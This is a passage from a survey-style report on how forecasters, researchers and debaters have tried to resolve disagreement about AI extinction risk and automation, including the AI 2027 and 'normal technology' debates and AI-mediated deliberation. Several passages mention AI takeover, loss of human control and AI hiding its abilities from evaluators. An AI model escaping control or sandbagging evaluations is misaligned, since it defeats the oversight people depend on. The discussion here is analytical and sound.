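The rankings are also uncertain. To see how much they depended on who took part, the researchers repeatedly drew 11 members at random from each group, allowing repeats. Transformative growth stayed near the top for the concerned group in almost every sample. The question about superforecasters ranked above each of the skeptics' other questions in about 75% of samples, but much of the order below it seemed to be due to chance.

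Extra time could reverse an answer. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question about two escalating disasters, the median member expected to raise their estimate to 37% if the disasters happened. After about an hour on a more detailed version, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's original estimate. Some members may have concluded that disasters would force governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the participants' forecasts and the analysis code, so other researchers can check how much the results depend on particular choices in the analysis.

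### Finding better questions

The same institute tried another way of finding informative questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would substantially change the estimate. They could also name events that would matter only if an earlier one had happened, so the result is a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules.

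Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how it would affect their forecast of extinction. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with the 10 AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than every platform question. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

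The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and society failing to respond effectively, achieved 6.3% of a perfect question's score. The second, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would restrict people's lives on a large scale by 2030, for instance by freezing assets belonging to 1% of a country's population for over a year or keeping 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election. Such restrictions resemble the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A question about revenue from deep learning came third at 1.7%, so some economic news could matter to forecasts of extinction. The best platform question scored only 0.28%.

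The comparison somewhat favors the new method. People on forecasting platforms often choose questions because they find them interesting, and nobody had selected the platform questions for what they might reveal about extinction. The eight forecasters were also relatively skeptical. McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative the questions were to them, not whether the answers would bring them closer to worried experts. The interviews did draw out concerns that the platforms had neglected. Questions about harm from AI made up 20% of the interview set and 7% of the platform set, and questions about alignment made up 20% and 12%, respectively.

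The experts in this study tended to favour questions about alignment and advanced capabilities, while the superforecasters tended to favour questions about concrete harms. The 2023 collaboration found a similar split, although both samples were small and drew on similar kinds of people. The interviews took a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, perhaps with help from language models.

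### Testing a proposed crux

Anyone who thinks they have found a better crux can test it with a few people from each side:

1. Write down the event, the deadline and the source that will settle the question. Choose a judge whom both sides accept, since a panel picked by one side may only reveal what that side believes.

2. Have each person privately estimate the chance of catastrophe, the chance of the event, and the chance of catastrophe if the event happens. The last estimate should include everything the event would reveal about the world. A strict AI law might reduce the danger and still be a bad sign, if only a frightening accident could have persuaded politicians to pass it.

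3. Work out what each person's answers imply if the event doesn't happen, and ask whether they believe it. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance can't also give the event a 10% chance and catastrophe a 50% chance if it happens, because those two figures alone imply at least 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to revise answers like these, and in the end dropped 13 of 647 sets of forecasts as impossible or implausible.

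4. Calculate the value of information for each person and the value of discrimination for each pair. The figure to beat is a reduction of about 5% in the median pair's disagreement. Then repeat the calculation with each person's own estimate of how likely the event is, to see whether the narrowing depends on one of them being wrong about it.

5. Ask people to explain which way the event would move them, and to describe a weak case and a strong case that would both count. If they are imagining different events, rewrite the question and collect new forecasts, preferably after more than ten minutes' thought.

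6. Keep the answers until the deadline and compare them with what people actually do. People can misjudge their own reactions, as some concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration apparently did with new policies.

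## Public debates and jointly written statements

When people argue about AI in public, researchers usually don't record their forecasts before and after. The transcript or signed text shows what each person conceded, but seldom whether anyone's estimate changed. Participants also choose their opponents, so those who agree to a friendly debate may be more willing to compromise than others who share their views.

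### Two texts from April 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on forecasting at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon surpass people at every kind of thinking. If developers have aligned these systems, people live alongside them; otherwise, the systems replace humanity. Two weeks later, by coincidence, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which change takes decades.

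The AI 2027 scenario was never meant to come true in every detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, describes a trade-off between making a scenario specific and making it likely. AI 2027's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when writing began.

One side of this pair fears extinction and expects machines to take over most work soon, while the other expects AI to spread slowly. Their debates are relevant to how fast AI will change the economy and whether people can control it, but not to how to bring together people like Ana and Ben, who already agree about the economy.

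### What each side conceded

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already met in November 2024, on Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). The hosts wanted to find common ground, and interviewed them separately before bringing them together. Kokotajlo gave a 20% chance that AI would kill everyone, a 70% chance of some catastrophe, and a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. They defined AGI as AI that can do any economically valuable task. Narayanan gave at most a 1% chance of AGI by 2029 or 2030, and found one in a million easier to believe than 50%.

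Narayanan accepted that AI might automate AI research within five or ten years, but doubted that its skills would carry over to thousands of other professions. When Narayanan said that a society relying on alignment to keep it safe has already lost, Kokotajlo wondered whether two years at OpenAI had lowered his own standards. Both supported laws requiring companies to disclose their progress, and both said they had agreed more than they expected. Nobody asked them for their probabilities again. One host, Anna Rothschild, was slightly more frightened at the end than at the start, but reassured that the two could agree on so much.

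Lifland and Kapoor debated online on 6 May 2025. MacKenzie had announced the event for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *AI as Transformative or Normal Technology*. According to Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slower future was plausible, though less likely than his own. Kapoor expected people to keep jobs checking AI's work, but Lifland thought AI would soon do the checking too. Both wanted more transparency about what AI models can do and better government preparation for shocks such as job losses. Kalish reports no probabilities from either debater.

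Kokotajlo and Narayanan discussed the reasons for their disagreement further in Bankless' *AI Debate* (June 2025). Kokotajlo defined superintelligence as AI that is better than the best humans at every relevant cognitive task, even if only slightly. Narayanan replied that most tasks are like writing, not chess. A computer can beat people at chess by calculating more, he argued, but writers are limited by what they know about the world and by how far any text can persuade.

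Kokotajlo's team had estimated that AI slightly better than the best researchers would speed up AI research about 25-fold. In one method, they compared AI that thinks 30 times as fast as people to a company working 30 times as fast with a thirtieth of the computing power. They asked researchers how much such a shortage would slow them down, then combined that slowdown with the 30-fold speedup. To estimate how quickly the rest of the economy could be automated, Kokotajlo started from how quickly American factories switched to building planes in the Second World War. He guessed that superintelligence could make a similar switch three to five times as fast, and so automate the economy in about a year.

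Narayanan thought the law would slow companies down. For example, a Canadian ruling required Air Canada to compensate a passenger for a loss caused by wrong information from its customer service chatbot. Kokotajlo agreed that companies were cautious for now, but expected governments afraid of losing to China to remove such obstacles. He also admitted that his greatest worry about *AI 2027* was that it might encourage the race it described.

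Each then named a condition that would move him closer to the other's view. Narayanan said that if AI abilities sped up massively and research on controlling AI didn't, "we're in a bad place". Kokotajlo said that another 15 years before superintelligence would make him much more optimistic. They therefore disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, by contrast, the two groups agreed that powerful AI would probably come this century and still disagreed about extinction.

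### Why a middle position is hard to find

That summer AI Futures Project published its critical reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argued that the boldest users, not the most careful, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals might take years to approve an AI tool, but one study had found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* with another survey, in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys probably measured different things, but the two sides were now disagreeing about the present as well as the future. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that each side seemed to grow more certain as more evidence came out.

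They think a middle position is hard to find because each view is a bundle of assumptions that support one another, so someone who takes half of each may contradict themselves. The two sides also disagree on the cruxes. AI Futures Project's main one is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor had hardly mentioned it, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, where a better design can't remove them. They conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

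But the same guide's arguments about the economy barely overlap with its arguments about safety, and it acknowledges that a reader could coherently believe one set and reject the other. For example, someone could expect AI to spread slowly and still think that people will eventually lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point because they expected both sides to keep talking past each other. They preferred moderated conversations, edited before publication, in which people can safely ask stupid questions. They had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. AI Futures Project called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

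### The joint article

On 12 November 2025 the two sides published a list of 11 points of agreement. The list came out of a two-day workshop that July, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Participants from both sides had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others edited it until it represented their views.

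Much of the article depends on "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Five of the points are forecasts. In December 2026 they stand as follows:

1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. It will spread gradually, work mostly as a tool, be unable to operate alone for long, and speed up research without transforming its pace. This is under strain. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The article sets no threshold for a "dramatic" acceleration, so its signatories could still disagree about whether this is one.

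2. Strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology. This remains untested. In results that Anthropic published in November 2026, its best public model matched human professionals on only 41% of a set of real freelance projects.

3. AI may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles. This is coming true early. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest set, with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one.

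4. Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029. Early that year people will still do most jobs and AI won't be able to discover new science independently, and by the end of the year AI may still bungle errands such as booking a flight. The part about science has already failed if mathematics counts, because OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science, in October 2026. The part about errands still looks reasonable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, the five best models got at least 96% of easy questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently.

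5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. Nobody can score this, because it has no deadline and no measure.

The other six points concern policy. The signatories agree that alignment is unsolved and shouldn't be the last line of defence, and that current AI shouldn't run critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They want governments to build technical expertise and to watch for rapid AI progress made in secret. They also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

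The two sides really do agree on the measures for disclosure, audits and whistleblowers, since anyone who signed the article and then opposed such a law would be contradicting themselves. Elsewhere they can read the same sentence differently. People who expect AI to matter about as much as the internet can accept that it is "at least as big a deal as the internet", and so can people who expect it to be the most important technology in history. Both sides agree not to rely on alignment alone, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen consider alignment extremely important for strong AGI, because they expect other controls to fail. Kapoor and Narayanan have more confidence in those controls. They also think strong AGI can't come from a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. They think the "normal" period could last for decades,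 while their co-authors think it will more likely than not end within ten years.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. In April their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. They attribute the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, so the debates may not have contributed. Kapoor and Narayanan gave no dates, though they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The article contains no estimates of extinction risk.

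A forecast that both sides make also does little to show which side is right. Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI to do well on benchmarks and had said in advance that high scores wouldn't mean it could do the corresponding jobs, so the ARC-AGI result gives them little reason to change their minds. The failed forecast about science is more informative. The *AI 2027* team had accepted that set of predictions "only barely", so its failure counts somewhat more against Kapoor and Narayanan. The group said it was working on measures that would distinguish the two futures early.

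### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on beliefs

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, judges can agree on a ruling without sharing a theory of law. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed this approach for AI policy, so that people worried about present harms could work with those worried about distant ones.

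The main strength of disclosure is that people can support it without first settling the argument about extinction. Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose their progress so that the public can react before AGI arrives, and Narayanan wants disclosure because it helps with the harms he expects. They supported the same law even though their probabilities of AGI differed by a factor of at least 50. On Undark's podcast, Narayanan suggested that policy would be easier to agree on than facts. Kokotajlo called this a bold claim, but they agreed about transparency almost immediately afterwards. The September guide ranks common ground on policy above shared beliefs. It argues that even easy measures will be hard to enact, and that if the two sides can't manage those, there is little hope for radical ones.

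The same approach can work for jobs. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sets out three views: AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. Tawil argues that the case for starting to act now doesn't depend on which view is right.

Such agreements can break down once someone has to write the details. The joint article calls for independent audits but has no rule for what happens when a model fails one. Two people who support audits could therefore disagree about the response. One who thinks the model might escape control would want its developer to stop training it, while one who thinks harm arises when organisations use AI might only want hospitals and banks to restrict its use.

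Agreement is even harder on measures with serious downsides. Narayanan and Kapoor reject non-proliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, because they think society becomes more resilient when many people can use AI to defend themselves. AI Futures Project defends some limits of this kind, such as rules for large companies and treaties between countries. It also insists that anyone weighing these trade-offs consider the possibility that AI is the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced. Because one side considers the danger remote, the two sides can't settle how much to sacrifice to prevent it without addressing that difference in beliefs.

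### Clancy and Besiroglu on economic growth

In spring 2023 Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, debated what would happen to the economy if AI could do most or all human tasks. Clancy explains in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that they wrote to each other in a shared online document over a few months. Asterisk magazine published the result that June.

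Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?* defines "explosive growth" as at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for at least a decade. In output per person, that is about 20% a year instead of 2%, so ten years would bring as much growth as the previous 90. Assuming AI could do the vast majority of human tasks, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance, while Clancy gave it 10% to 20%, "depending on how I'm feeling".

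Besiroglu bases his argument on the economics of ideas. Any number of people can use the same equation at once, whereas a building has limited room. Doubling the number of workers and machines therefore more than doubles output, because the extra workers also produce ideas that everyone can use. More output once allowed populations to grow, which produced more ideas and faster growth. The speed of human reproduction limits that cycle, but people can build AI workers as fast as they can build chips.

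Clancy answered with a model in which invention requires many tasks, all of them essential. If machines take over 1% of these tasks each year and the people who did them move to the remaining ones, those tasks have about 1% more workers. But inventions get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more hours. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2% however long automation goes on. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or machines take over every task.

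Besiroglu accepted that explosive growth most likely requires accelerating or full automation, but expected AI to provide it. He argued that even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated, a vast supply of digital workers could raise output ten- or a hundredfold, which would be explosive if it happened within a few decades. He noted that the computing power used to train AI had grown about 100-million-fold in ten years, though the rate he gave, a doubling every six months, gives only about a million-fold. Clancy replied that economic growth hadn't accelerated in that time, and that "a billion little bottlenecks" would get in the way, since crops take time to grow, drugs need trials, and audiences want to see human performers. Besiroglu thought AI could shorten many of these delays, for instance by testing hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of one by one.

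At the end, Besiroglu said extreme confidence either way was unwarranted and thought a probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable. That range includes his original 65%, so it is unclear whether he had changed his mind. Clancy gave no new figure, though he had granted early on that growth had accelerated before and could do so again. Two years later Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, so the exchange evidently hadn't turned him against the idea of full automation.

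Both men assumed very capable AI, so their disagreement was about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues later found the same pattern among economists. The two men hardly mentioned extinction, but one of Clancy's reasons for doubt also applies to it. He distrusts long chains of reasoning about unprecedented situations. He suspects that if intelligence is of limited use for predicting what happens in them, a much more intelligent machine may change the world less than people expect. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration similarly distrusted theory.

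Clancy proposed meeting again once output per person has tripled. At 2% growth a year that would take about 55 years, and at 20% about six.

### The 2021 conversations among people who fear extinction

Researchers who take extinction risk seriously also disagree among themselves. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky held long text-chat conversations with several of them, including Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, and others added comments. MIRI published the conversations as a series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), which ended with a discussion between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah in February 2022.

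Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how suddenly AI would become superhuman. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before anyone built a superintelligence, so his "slow takeoff" meant AI would have large effects sooner. Yudkowsky thought AI might become dangerous with much less economic warning. They were arguing, in effect, about whether mass substitution of labour would come before the danger. Yudkowsky's argument with Ngo was more abstract. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky thought concepts such as recursive self-improvement apply well to the real world, while Ngo thought reality was messier, or at least that nobody had shown the concepts apply so well.

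Yudkowsky and Christiano spent hours looking for a prediction on which they disagreed enough to bet. Yudkowsky maintained that the eventual outcome was easier to predict than how it would come about, which makes his view hard to test in the meantime. They eventually compared forecasts on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI reached that standard in July 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*).

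The result favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two, but both had thought it unlikely, and a mathematics competition is weak evidence about whether AI will kill people. The participants didn't set out to record their estimates of extinction risk before and after, so the series can't show whether the conversations changed those estimates. They shared a fear of extinction and spent a great deal of time on the discussion, but they still didn't agree about how AI would develop.

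### Extinction against full automation

Direct exchanges between people who fear extinction and people who want full automation are scarce. When Besiroglu announced Mechanize in 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried in *You Better Mechanize* to reconstruct the founders' reasons. He concluded that the company made sense if one believed, as he didn't, that AGI was fairly far off and its problems would be easy to solve, and that the founders didn't mind some outcomes he minded very much. Although the post is commentary rather than dialogue, it describes the founders more fairly than the label "traitor" does.

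The 2026 debates have mostly been about extinction alone. On 6 June, Liron Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates*, defended the claims that superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody will align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a deadly outcome. He faced challengers one at a time before an audience in Berkeley, which voted on when to replace them. These votes can end a conversation just as the debaters are getting to their real disagreement. On another episode, Shapira interviewed Emad Mostaque, who wrote *The Last Economy*. Mostaque expects AI to upend the economy but also gives doom a 50% chance, which is hard to reconcile with the view that extinction is a distraction.

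A better subject for the two camps to debate might be the milestone in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. AI would reach it once it could keep the power stations running, repair its own hardware, and mine quartz for new chips even if everyone died in a plague. One speaker thinks AI would have to be this self-sufficient before it could drive humanity extinct, and expects self-sufficiency to come fairly late. Kokotajlo told Bankless that a self-sustaining robot economy would probably exist by 2030. Someone who expects full automation should also expect AI to become self-sufficient at some point. Each side could forecast when AI will reach the milestone and how likely extinction would be in the ten years after. If their dates matched but their extinction estimates didn't, they would know to stop arguing about automation and discuss whether people could still control machines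 that could run without them.

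## Trials of dialogue with the public and in other scientific disputes

Public debaters seldom give their probabilities both before and after an exchange, but the audience did at a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026. The talk was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and listeners answered the same questions at the start and the end. In disputes unrelated to AI risk, psychologists and neuroscientists have had opponents design experiments together and have tested chatbots that argue with people or mediate between them.

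### An evening at Harvard

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for 35 minutes and raised objections collected beforehand, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Questions from the audience took another 13 minutes.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report the answers of 89 people, about half the audience, who completed surveys both before and after the event. The main question asked them to choose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the average, taking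 the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

People who knew less about the subject moved more (the table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it):

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
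| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Someone who has read a lot about AI risk has already taken most of these arguments into account, so hearing them again should change their view less. Even so, the well-read group became slightly more worried. The drop in worry among self-described experts comes from two people. If experts whose views changed were equally likely to become more or less worried, both would become less worried one time in four.

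All the groups started with similar estimates, but by the end the newcomers were more worried than the experts. People may raise their estimates when they first hear the arguments, then lower them after hearing the counterarguments. A third survey a few months later could have tested this.

The Harvard event had no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed without the talk. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, a study of discussions in six countries, also surveyed people who took no part in the 10 hours of deliberation. At Harvard, 40 people answered the first survey but have no matching second one. If they were harder to convince, the average rise is too high. Some who stayed may have felt they ought to look persuaded, although the poll was anonymous. They also rated their earlier familiarity with the topic only after the talk,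 so those who found it striking might have underrated what they had known. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper about it.

The results fit Field's suggestion that teaching the basic concepts could change minds, but mainly for newcomers who had chosen to hear a talk about extinction. They provide little evidence about experts who doubt the danger. The median skeptic in the 2023 AI-risk collaboration gave an estimate of 0.12%, and could have raised it 40-fold while still choosing the answer "under 5%".

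The survey had no questions about work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained public action, and that people are more concerned about nearer harms such as job disruption. This may help campaigners decide what to talk about, but it isn't evidence of how likely extinction or job disruption is.

### What scientists say after working with an opponent

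Adversarial collaboration has a longer record in psychology and economics than in the study of AI risk. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 such projects, and 29 from 13 projects replied. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One person in the last group thought each theory had "evolved a bit". Another objected that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

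A third of these scientists said yes when asked whether "either of you" had shifted, but some may have meant only the other side, so the share who changed their own minds may be smaller. Five thought their opponent hadn't moved far enough given the evidence, and nobody said that the results had favoured the opponent. If any of the 13 projects had a clear loser, that person either didn't reply or didn't think they had lost. An arbiter who had worked on several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but said the results hadn't warranted it because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

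Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, and Isch and colleagues relied on people's memories instead of measuring their beliefs before and after collaborating. Tetlock and Clark also take part in such projects and recommend them. The most convincing finding, though modest, is that 27 of the 29 respondents would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances, and that most thought the work was better than their usual research. They advised choosing opponents carefully, appointing a neutral arbiter, and writing down predictions in advance.

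The 2023 AI-risk collaboration couldn't end with an experiment, but even scientists who can run one find it hard to settle an argument.

### Seven years on two theories of consciousness

A 2021 survey counted 29 theories of consciousness, according to The New York Times (2025). In 2018 the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni and others began planning a test of two of them. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed, holds that people become conscious of something when regions at the front of the brain broadcast information about it to the rest. Integrated information theory, from Giulio Tononi and colleagues, holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network influence one another, and places it mainly at the back of the brain.

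Before the experiment reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), supporters of the two theories agreed publicly on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data so that neither side could adjust the analysis to suit itself. They showed 256 people clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for up to a second and a half, and recorded brain activity with MRI scanners in 120 people, magnetic sensors in 102, and electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients. They refined their methods on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

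| | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the picture | The front must hold it | The back holds it, and the front adds nothing | Both held the type of picture, but the front held little about which way a face was turned |
| How activity changes over time | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Steady activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts | The front showed only the first burst; the back stayed active, but its information about direction faded |
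| Which areas synchronise | The front with areas that recognise faces or objects, briefly | Areas at the back with one another, throughout | The planned test supported neither; a later, exploratory one suited workspace theory better |

The missing second burst is hard for workspace theory to explain. People notice when a picture vanishes, so the theory implies that the front of the brain should have broadcast the change. The equipment had detected the first burst there and responses to the disappearance elsewhere. Integrated information theory's failed prediction about synchrony is easier to excuse, because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front.

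Neither camp gave up its theory. Tononi's side thought the results supported its main claim, and suggested that the missing synchrony might be due to too few electrodes or might occur at lower frequencies. Defenders of the rival theory replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* that several results confirmed their predictions. They added that an experiment with only clearly visible pictures couldn't test their central claim, which concerns the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. That criticism is reasonable, but the leaders of both theories had approved the design before anyone collected data.

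Outsiders were harsher. In 2023, after the first results came out, 124 experts signed a letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds", but nobody seems to have measured whether they did. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that projects like this take years, cost millions of dollars and may not eliminate any theory, since theorists can revise their theories in the meantime.

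AI experts would find such a test harder still, because they can't run an experiment on extinction. They could test smaller claims, such as whether AI systems hide their abilities from evaluators. But Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, who are working on another consciousness collaboration, warn in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025) that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test peripheral points. Their partial remedy is to run several experiments and have each theorist state in advance how confident they are in each prediction. A failed prediction then counts for more if the theorist was sure of it. This approach would suit disputes about work quite well. Two economists could agree on which firms to follow, how large a fall in hiring would count as replacement by AI, and how surprised each would be to see it.

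### Giving AI a part in the argument

Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), a blog post about psychology research, says that adversarial collaborations rarely end decisively and suggests letting AI declare a winner. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues gave AI a smaller role in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026). Two camps of psychologists agreed that people overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures, but disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when that group is also a minority in the viewer's own community.

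Language models sorted the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The scientists refined the drafts into two experiments that varied both the faces and the participants' communities. The experiments confirmed the extra overestimation, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged when they saw the results. So opponents' views can converge, at least on a narrow question that an experiment can answer. No comparison group worked without AI, so the convergence may be due to the experiments rather than the AI's help.

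Other researchers have used AI to argue with people directly. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against it in a short conversation. Average confidence fell by 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by 5 points for the other beliefs.

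Everyone in this experiment talked to a chatbot that argued against them, so the falls in confidence are before-and-after differences with no control group for comparison. The researchers also kept only people who started with at least 50% confidence, and some of them would probably have given a lower figure the second time even without the conversation. An earlier experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand is better evidence that the conversations work. Its control group talked to the AI about something unrelated, and the effect on the other participants lasted at least two months.

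To test whether it matters who seems to be talking, Boissin and colleagues randomly assigned people to be told that they were chatting with an AI or with an expert, and found no difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people rated a chatbot as less neutral when it was labelled as an AI than when it was labelled as a human. In the debates that *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes, people who thought their opponent was an AI were more likely to move towards its view, but they may have guessed that it was an AI because they had changed their minds. On balance, the arguments seem to matter more than the label. This may not hold in a dispute about AI itself, because someone who fears that AI systems will deceive people has a special reason to distrust an AI that says they won't.

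Conversation can also improve without changing anyone's position. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in randomly chosen online political arguments an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Their opinions on policy stayed the same. Friendly exchanges between AI experts, such as those between Kokotajlo and Narayanan, may likewise benefit them without bringing their forecasts closer.

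### Writing a statement everyone will accept

The AI system known as the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tries to find common ground in a group. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains how it works on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
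3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice count of these predicted votes picks the best.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it by the same method.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the AI system with 5,734 people, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided after using it, but sharing opinions alone did not reduce division. The revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group.

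A system like this could probably have drafted the joint article by the *AI 2027* team and the proponents of the normal-technology position, including phrases broad enough for both sides to accept, such as "at least as big a deal as the internet". The system favours wording that people will endorse, and Ana and Ben could both endorse a sentence about taking extinction seriously without changing their estimates.

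Researchers can tell whether a group has also become more accurate only where they know the truth. Boissin and colleagues chose beliefs that experts reject, so a fall in confidence was presumably an improvement. A chatbot that argued equally well for false beliefs might have moved people just as far in the wrong direction. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) describes an experiment designed to address this problem. People with mainstream or skeptical views judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some heard from a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half the time, so anyone who always believed it would do no better than chance. Others heard two AI systems argue opposite sides, which made their judgments more accurate.

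This is encouraging for debates between AI experts, but the participants were judging claims about which there is a lot of evidence, and nobody can yet check an answer about extinction in 2100. The same experiment would be better suited to claims about how many tasks AI has taken over so far.

### Delphi and double crux

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is one of two older methods that have been popular for making disagreement among experts more productive. Experts answer separately and anonymously, an organiser sends them a summary of the answers and often the reasons, and they may then revise. In an early study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds, their answers were within a factor of about two or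 three of each other, though the estimates were never tested against a real attack.

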